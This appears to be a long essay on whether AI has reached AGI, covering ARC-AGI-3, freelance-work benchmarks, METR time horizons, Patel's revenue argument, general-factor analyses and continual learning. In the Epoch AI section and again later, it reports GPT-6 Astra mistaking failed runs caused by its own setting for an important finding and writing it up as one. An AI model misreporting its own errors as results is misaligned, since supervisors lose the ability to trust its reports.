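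Another reason for caution is that the score leaves out prior knowledge, P in Chollet's formula. It counts a model's moves in a game, which measure its experience, E. Astra's prior knowledge is whatever useful knowledge it gained in training, possibly including practice on similar games. ARC Prize tried to limit such knowledge by making the hidden games unlike both the public ones and existing video games. That makes memorised solutions an unlikely explanation for a score of 99.9%, but it doesn't show that Astra would need as little experience as a person if both began with the same knowledge.

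Critics can fairly complain that a test can never mark the arrival of AGI if its makers replace it whenever a machine passes. ARC Prize had encouraged people to expect that *ARC-AGI-3* would mark it. Its preview page called the test "the first eval that measures human-like intelligence in AI" and said AGI would arrive with a system that "matches the learning efficiency of humans". About a year later, the foundation reported that Astra had surpassed human parity by the test's measure of efficiency, and began discussing what to test next.

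ARC Prize can reply that the series was meant to track a shrinking gap. In its technical report, revised in April 2026 when the best models still scored below 1%, it calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". According to TBPN Digest (2026), the foundation had started on a fourth version by the time it launched the third, and was planning a fifth. So it did not invent the policy of making new versions to avoid conceding that Astra had won. But this reply implies that no version of the test was ever sufficient. Each version can show that a model lacks something people can do, but passing it shows only that any remaining gap lies elsewhere.

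ARC Prize holds that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more such gaps, which depends partly on where people look. The foundation is now considering how to test AI for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. Most people could do neither on request in a 90-minute session, so testing these abilities would be hard to reconcile with the series' original principle of using tasks that ordinary people find easy.

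## How well do models that pass these milestones do real jobs?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are closed and have fixed goals, unlike nearly all jobs, so paid work has become the usual next test. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had already proposed an employment test in 2005, which measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists it among proposed AGI tests, and OpenAI and Patel also define AGI in terms of work.

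One reason for the renewed interest is that benchmark scores seem to be rising faster than AI's effect on the economy. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, attribute the difference partly to the benchmarks, because designers often restrict them to tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for a particular test.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* mostly from work that people had already done for money. They bought samples of finished projects from freelancers they hired through Upwork, a site where clients commission remote work. The index contains 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture, graphic design and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some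 took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files. A trained evaluator compares its work with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

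The table shows how the automation rate has risen. The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
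| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In a little over a year, the best agents went from completing about six of these projects to nearly a hundred. Some of the improvement came from the better harnesses that the Center for AI Safety used in its mid-2026 tests. The agents are probably closer to human performance than 41.3% suggests, because a second freelancer would not always match the first. The professionals had chosen which samples to sell, and presumably left out their weakest work.

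However, the rate gives a $200 logo the same weight as a $10,000 building design. An agent that succeeded mainly on small projects could complete 41% of projects but earn a much smaller share of the money. A client would also need to check every project, since nobody knows in advance which ones the agent will get right.

Mazeika and colleagues left out work they couldn't turn into a test, including physical work, projects that required dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Every remaining brief contains the information needed to finish the job, whereas in many jobs finding out what the client wants is a large part of the work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that high scores would show that AI is useful, but not that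 it could automate whole professions.

Patel gives an example of what such tests can miss. A biologist told an AI researcher that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel agrees, but points out that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist has a hundred other small tasks, many of which change from day to day. Training a model for each task would cost more than it was worth, whereas an employee learns them on the job.

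### Work at one research institute

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded them against the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. None of the work was good enough to use without revision.

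Hong and colleagues explain that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because they tended to meet the easier ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it, so a supervisor would have had to check the experiment itself.

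Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again used Epoch's tasks to test six models, including the two that scored highest on an index combining many benchmarks. None met the standard for employees.

Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no model has passed. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always fail the remaining ones, however much of Epoch's work they have taken over. The change in the number of tasks handed over to models would measure progress better.

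GPT-6 Astra also scores much lower on other work tests than on mathematics. OpenAI reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI classes as professional work, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. On Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI classes as computer use (operating software to do things like fill in forms or update customer records), Astra scored 59.3% and Sol 53.6%. Popular earlier models scored below 25% on tasks from more than 50 industries in a Berkeley study published in the summer, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026).

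### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

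METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

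```
probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)
```

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the probability is 0.8, so it is always shorter than h.

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), 25 minutes for 80% success. These estimates imply that k is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at an eight-hour task about 26% of the time, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't estimate 99% horizons because accurate estimates would require many more very short tasks.

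A model with a 50% success rate may also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could safely give those tasks to the model.

By early 2026 the estimates had become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's 80% horizon was a little over an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed on just five of those 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest. By May, METR was warning that measurements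 above 16 hours were unreliable.

The growth rate of the horizons is better established than their length. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Equal multiples may not represent equal progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

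METR gives several reasons why even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that a model could do a day's work in any job. Its human testers were like new contractors, who know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. An experienced employee would finish many of the same tasks sooner, so the horizon is shorter when measured in that employee's time. Real work is also less clearly specified, and models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

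METR's newest results include less clearly specified work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially on a task set that now included much longer tasks. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

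Developers' own records seem to show a similar difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how long a research task their models could complete. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured these horizons; Naam estimated them from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Errors in the estimates may explain some of the difference, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

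### More code and more products

Studies of firms can show whether success at separate tasks increases the firms' output. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

That can happen even if the code is good. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, so the team can release only 1.3 times as much. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56% more unless AI also sped up the other steps.

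Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the gains can reach the final product. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. If so, faster work on parts of the process has sped up the whole, an effect that Demirer, Musolff and Yang mostly did not find.

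This evidence is harder to check, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also measures progress by benchmark scores, so it can't show whether those scores reflect usefulness at work. Anthropic may also be unusual, since its staff know the models exceptionally well and much of their work produces results that a program can check. People were still necessary even there, and in September METR (2026) considered it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

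METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment that separated the effect of better models from other changes at a firm. Researchers randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had them speed up a program for training a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The experiment used only one task, and a program's running time is easy to measure. The result is good evidence that newer models help more with this kind of work, but it doesn't show how much they would help a manager or a lawyer.

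### Patel's argument from revenue

Patel argues that the market has already tested whether models can replace knowledge workers. People often attribute AI's limited economic effect to slow adoption of new technology by firms. Patel calls this explanation "cope", an excuse for abilities that the models lack.

Patel compared an AGI with a new employee. Skilled immigrants can be useful soon after they arrive, without any reorganisation of the economy. An AGI should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person is risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, but they could copy an AGI that had already done the job well. Companies would therefore adopt AGI faster than they hire people, and would pay trillions of dollars a year for it. They were paying far less than that in December 2025, so Patel concluded that the models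 were nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

By Patel's figures, knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and the revenue of AI companies was "4 orders of magnitude off", or 10,000 times smaller. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, that would put AI revenue at $3 billion. But in November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company alone expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. The gap was therefore closer to three orders of magnitude than four.

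Allowing for the mistake, revenue still doesn't suggest that models were already doing most knowledge work. Even if AI companies' revenue had reached $200 billion by late 2026, ten times Altman's figure for OpenAI, it would be less than 1% of $30 trillion. Patel expects hundreds of billions in revenue by 2030, with some knowledge work still not automated.

Revenue is an unreliable measure of ability, though, because it depends on price. If several companies sold models that could do a $50,000 job, competition might push the price down to the cost of running them, perhaps a few hundred dollars. AI could then do all knowledge work while its developers earned only a small fraction of the wages it replaced. Patel predicts that competition between AI companies will stay fierce, which makes this more plausible. The share of work that AI does would be a better test of Patel's definition than its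 developers' revenue.

Firms may also need to reorganise before they can use a new technology well. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories adopted electricity. Many first replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the same shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, after factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the work. A firm that uses AI to write code but still reviews every change by hand may be at a similar early stage.

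Patel can reply that factories had to change to suit the electric motor, whereas an AGI could adapt to the firm, as a new employee does. This reply is strong if AGI means something that can take over a whole job, but weaker for jobs that require more than ability. Even a skilled immigrant doctor may need years to get a licence, and a hospital that used an AI doctor would have to settle who was responsible for its mistakes.

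Low revenue in 2025 was therefore good evidence that models could not simply take an employee's place, and the Remote Labor Index showed this more directly. But revenue can't show how quickly that is changing. The index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and a model released in November 2026 has had almost no time to affect how firms work.

Revenue from models might not rise steadily even if their ability does. In a version of the essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Patel argues that the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. Comparing models with an average worker would therefore overstate the revenue they can generate, and their economic effect could grow very suddenly once they match the best people in a field.

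## Why did the separate abilities not add up to agreed AGI?

In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve almost all of FrontierMath's research-level problems, but its work on Epoch AI's own tasks fell short of what the institute expects from its staff. A person who could do that mathematics could almost certainly learn the office work too. Researchers have several explanations for this contrast, which lead to different expectations about future models.

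### What a score stands for

Researchers infer a model's mathematical ability from its answers to questions, much as psychologists infer a personality trait from a questionnaire. Psychologists call the inferred quality a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores accurately reflect that construct. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) objects that AI researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were abilities. Users care about a model's mathematical ability because it determines whether the model can file their taxes or price their insurance.

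A test can be valid for people but not for machines. For example, people seem to need common sense to resolve Winograd's sentences, but language models turned out not to need much of it.

Validity can also decline when developers aim for a high score. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its mathematical ability and skills that help only on this test, such as familiarity with its question formats. Model A has an ability of 60 and model B has 70, and each gets 5 more points from test-specific skills, so they score 65 and 75, which is the right order. A's developer then trains it on thousands of similar questions, which adds 15 points of test-specific skill. A now scores 80 and comes first, though its ability is still 60. This can happen without cheating, because a developer who tries many training methods and keeps whichever scores highest will also favour test-specific skills if they are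 easier to acquire than ability. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

Kearns hopes that the flaws of individual tests will average out when many tests are combined. If 25 tests each have an independent error of about 10 points, their average has an error of about 2 points (10/√25). But averaging doesn't remove flaws that the tests share. If none of the 25 tests requires a model to learn from a colleague over several months, their average doesn't measure that ability.

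Tests being poor proxies explains why scores can exaggerate an ability, but not how models achieved results that nobody could have rehearsed. Claude did not help prove the Riemann hypothesis by learning the format of a test. Leading models do have a great deal of mathematical ability, but we still need to explain why it is such a poor guide to their other abilities.

### Abilities that go together in people

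In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor, *g*, explains this pattern. One way to estimate the strength of such a factor is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, this sum accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. With four tests, that is 62.5% if r is 0.5 and 25% if the tests are uncorrelated.

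In people, a general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). General factors calculated from different sets of tests have correlations above 0.95. They also predict educational attainment and job performance, so an employer can learn something about an applicant's work from a test that hardly resembles the job.

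Psychologists disagree about why different mental abilities are correlated in people. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Others think that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes, or that developing one ability in childhood helps develop others. On all these accounts, the correlations depend on how human minds work and develop, so a machine that acquired its abilities differently need not show them. Deep Blue, which could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else, is an extreme example.

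Researchers have nonetheless repeatedly found a strong general factor in LLMs. Krakauer reports that a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac found a factor accounting for about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one accounting for 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer's own figure was 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks.

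Part of this is progress over time. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart makes benchmarks look more closely related, because newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns suspects that much of the factor just measures model size.

More fundamentally, a general factor doesn't show that models are general in the way people are, because it describes differences between test-takers and can't reveal a weakness they all share. Suppose ten models score from 50% to 95% in mathematics and from 5% to 14% in counting objects, and rank in the same order on both tests. The correlation between the tests could be perfect even though the best model scores 95% in mathematics and only 14% in counting.

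People often call an uneven profile of abilities "jagged". GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest set but only 27.5% on the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*. *HumanSightBench* leaves out questions that are easy for models, but very few people who can solve FrontierMath problems would do so badly at counting.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons for the general factor in models' benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

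Epoch AI found a hint that abilities develop separately in a second, much weaker factor in benchmark scores. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not automatically produce exceptional mathematical ability. But the factor was only borderline statistically significant, and another Epoch AI analysis points the other way. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.79 between benchmarks of different kinds. If abilities were separate, benchmarks of the same kind should have had the higher correlation. Both figures rest on few observations, and the selection of models differed between benchmarks.

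Krakauer argues that models have been specialising. The general factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. When Krakauer instead added new models to the old ones one at a time, the factor always explained at least 90% of the variance on the same four benchmarks.

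Some users have also noticed that abilities don't always improve together in newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression, but a single score for general ability would not have shown such a change.

### Small errors and long tasks

A model may have every ability a job requires and still fail because the job has many steps. If it gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it will complete n steps without an error with probability pⁿ:

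| Success at each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

This would explain why a model can look very capable in a short test but be unreliable at work. It also means a small improvement can matter a lot. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on most benchmarks, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

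In 2023 Yann LeCun, one of the developers of convolutional networks, used this arithmetic to argue that models which write one token after another are bound to go wrong in long answers. But the calculation assumes that any error ruins the answer and that the model never corrects one. A model that fixes 90% of its errors would cut a 1% error rate to 0.1%, raising its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

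A model can correct almost all of its mistakes when a program can check its work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. If an average of one error per million lines had gone uncorrected, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about 4 in 100 million. The proof exists because Lean rejects invalid steps, which let Claude find and repair its mistakes.

Errors aren't independent either. They tend to cluster in tasks that are hard for a model, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*. METR's estimates for GPT-5 show the same clustering. If the model had faced a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, its 50% time horizon of 137 minutes would have implied an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. A constant risk would also give GPT-5 only a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task, whereas METR's curve gives about 26%. GPT-5 was therefore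 less reliable on short tasks and more reliable on long ones than a constant risk would imply, as one would expect if some tasks suited it and others didn't, whatever their length.

When each step depends on earlier ones, one mistake can also spoil everything after it. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, then mistook the missing answers for a finding. The many correct steps after the error made the conclusion look more convincing.

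Even in long jobs, much of the work may be easy to check along the way. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, gives the example of filing taxes, which a model could split into small tasks such as finding a receipt or filling in a field. The model also wouldn't have to be perfect to succeed. A prestigious accounting firm that Mowshowitz once hired forgot to include city tax.

But compounding errors can't explain failures on short tasks. In 2025, Patel complained mainly about jobs that take few steps, such as tidying a transcript or choosing a clip to post.

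### Learning that lasts

Patel blamed these failures on the lack of continual learning. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rated models at five out of ten on such tasks and complained that they stayed there, whereas human editors improve as they notice what works. He compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next one, but no student will learn to play by reading instructions, however good they become.

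A model that learned like an employee would have to pick up new skills from a few experiences, recognise which of its attempts had gone well, and keep the skills it already had. The last requirement is difficult because a network stores many skills in the same weights. Suppose a tiny model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With both weights at 1, it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Now it has to learn to output 3 for (1, 0). Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is 0, so the model now outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct outputs, but finding them requires training on the old example along with the new one.

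Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training data with the new, but doing so after every working day would be expensive. A day's work may also contain too few examples for current training methods to learn much from.

Models can instead keep a record of their experience as text. A long context lets a model reread past conversations, but it is finite, and the record has to be included again in every new conversation. Notes take up less space, but whoever writes them has to guess what will matter later. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement after summarising its work, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. Some skills may also be hard to put into words.

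Mowshowitz replied that Patel had barely explored what users can do with text and tools. Users can supply hundreds of thousands of tokens of examples, write the reason for an improvement into the code, have a model build a program for a task it performs badly, or retrain the model from time to time. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody had solved continual learning but expected developers to get similar results by other means.

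The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that reinforcement learning could work much like human learning on the job. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but these are differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also pointed out that models were failing at software tasks that take a person three hours, which is too short for a lack of on-the-job learning to be the main problem.

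Researchers had built tests of this kind of learning by 2025, and more followed in 2026. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) gives systems long series of related problems in six fields. In one series, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the system also has to discard outdated knowledge.

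To separate learning from existing ability, they ran each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated:

```
gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)
```

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves when it has its history. If it scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it, its gain is 15/60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, had an average gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. Systems often failed to revise early mistaken conclusions despite feedback, and they learned almost nothing on a series about patient survival.

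Asawa and colleagues concluded that a plain history works better than dedicated memory tools, but there are exceptions. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the test's online leaderboard, GPT-5.4 gained 22.4% with the memory tool Mem0 and 18.9% with a plain history. In late November, the leaderboard had no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody has published human scores for these tasks, so a gain of 25% may be closer to a person's than it sounds. The researchers tested only systems that store text, not methods that update a model's weights.

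Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on machine-learning research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents several series of related problems, usually with half an hour for each problem. Agents that kept their earlier conversations and files found good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led agents without a history by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the end the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with a history than without one.

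Qin and colleagues concluded that retaining experience and using it well are separate abilities. The tasks may also have contributed to the result, because if an agent can find a nearly optimal solution from scratch in half an hour, experience can only save it time. Most of the comparisons come from a single pair of runs.

Large developers are working on the problem too. On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced a "sleep phase" meant to let LLMs keep taking in new facts with less catastrophic forgetting. Google Research described LLMs as still largely static once deployed. The method that Lee and colleagues call sleep has a different purpose, which is to help a model use the text in front of it.

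GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give some support to both Patel and Mowshowitz. Its score rose sharply once it could keep its private reasoning between moves, so poor memory had been holding it back. But fixing this took two software settings rather than a new way of learning. A game is much shorter than a job, so the result doesn't show whether such settings would be enough for six months of work at a company.

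Another reason for caution is that critics have named a last missing ability before, and AI systems have sometimes gained it soon afterwards. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thought continual learning looked like a limitation that would last until somebody found a trick for it, as reinforcement learning on chains of thought had been the trick for reasoning.

### First steps

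Perhaps people were wrong about how far there was to go. Bar-Hillel, the philosopher who criticised McCarthy's airport example, warned against what Dreyfus later called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists four common fallacies in AI, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.

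An early success can mislead even when it is a real step forward, because some problems become visible only after others have been solved. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, illustrates this with self-driving cars. A car has to stay in its lane before its engineers can find out how it handles windblown rubbish, and it has to handle rubbish before it will drive enough miles to encounter many fire engines. When the essay was written, driverless cars had covered millions of miles, but one had driven into wet concrete, and people had found they could confuse the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

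Second Thoughts expected AGI to take decades for the same reason. The tasks that models had mastered needed no background knowledge of a particular workplace and no long process of revision. The essay therefore counted them as many examples of one achievement, not as progress toward work that does need such knowledge and revision.

This argument shows that success at one task is weak evidence that AGI is near, but not that AGI is far away. Engineers can't know in advance how many hidden problems remain, so the same warning would sound just as reasonable with one problem left as with many. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

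### What each explanation predicts

Most of these explanations are compatible. Tests such as chess and the Winograd sentences were misleading proxies partly because the abilities they stood for go together in people but not in machines. Better memory would also reduce compounding errors, since a model that remembered its mistakes could avoid repeating them. However, if developers have to work on every ability separately, no single advance will be enough, which contradicts the idea that continual learning is the only thing missing.

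Results from 2026 count against the strongest version of the proxy explanation, that high scores came mainly from preparation for tests. If that were true, models should have failed on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games and on open problems in mathematics. A weaker version, that scores overstate how useful models are at work, still fits Epoch AI's results. But the rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that the gap between scores and usefulness is closing for self-contained projects.

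LeCun's version of the error argument, that long outputs would inevitably fail, has held up worst. Models have since produced some of the longest correct proofs ever written. A more modest version has held up well. It is that models will do better on long tasks as their error rates fall, but will remain least dependable where nobody can check the intermediate steps.

If Patel is right, models will keep getting better at tasks with complete instructions, but an agent that has worked at a company for six months will be little better than one in its first week. No result from 2026 contradicts this, because no major test lasts six months. The progress on freelance projects, however, counts against any claim that models can't do much valuable work without continual learning. Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped in 2025, but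 nobody can test this estimate because progress didn't stop.

Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, gave the same odds for the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up the research needed.

According to the first-step argument, each success will reveal another gap. This prediction is so flexible that it is hard to refute. Second Thoughts also makes more specific claims, which are easier to check. It warned against assuming that models would soon manage long, creative and iterative work, but within about three years they were doing such work in mathematics. Its doubts about simply making the models of 2023 larger may still have been right, since much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning.

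A model with good continual learning would help decide between the remaining explanations. If its work improved in almost every job after a few months of experience, Patel would have been right about the main bottleneck in 2025. If it improved only in jobs its developers had also prepared it for, the contingent explanation would be more likely.

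## By whose definition has AGI been reached?

Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made this case in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that a narrow system such as Deep Blue performs only tasks its engineers had in mind, and that the models of 2023 no longer had this limit. Those models could discuss any topic people had written about online, in dozens of languages, and many could handle images as well as text. In-context learning was especially important to the argument because it lets a model attempt any task someone can describe, including tasks nobody thought of during training.

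The essay compares these models to the 1945 computer ENIAC. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it already had the key property of generality, because it could follow loops and conditional instructions and people could therefore program it for many purposes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way, even though those models invented citations and made arithmetic mistakes.

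The comparison is weaker than it looks because Turing worked out exactly what a general-purpose computer must be able to do, and nobody has done that for intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubted that Turing would have applied his idea of universality to intelligence.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also rejected any requirement about how an AGI works internally. A critic who says an AGI must manipulate logical symbols may be predicting that a system without them will fail some test. In that case, a system that passes proves the critic wrong. To a critic who would still object, they answered that passing a test should be sufficient, and that people should improve the test if it isn't. They admitted that existing tests were not good enough, since models had passed law and medical exams without being fit to practise.

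In their reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis accused those who said AGI had arrived of lowering the bar. They thought AGI had to be reliable, and the models of 2023 couldn't reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or keep to the rules of chess. They also denied that being useful for many purposes makes something generally intelligent. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games and later used them to train neural networks, but that doesn't make the chips AGI.

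Most of their examples of failure are out of date, and the comparison with chips misses an important difference, which is that people had to write new software for each new use of the chips, whereas a model can often start on a new task from a description. The demand for reliability holds up better, since even the best models still get some easy questions wrong.

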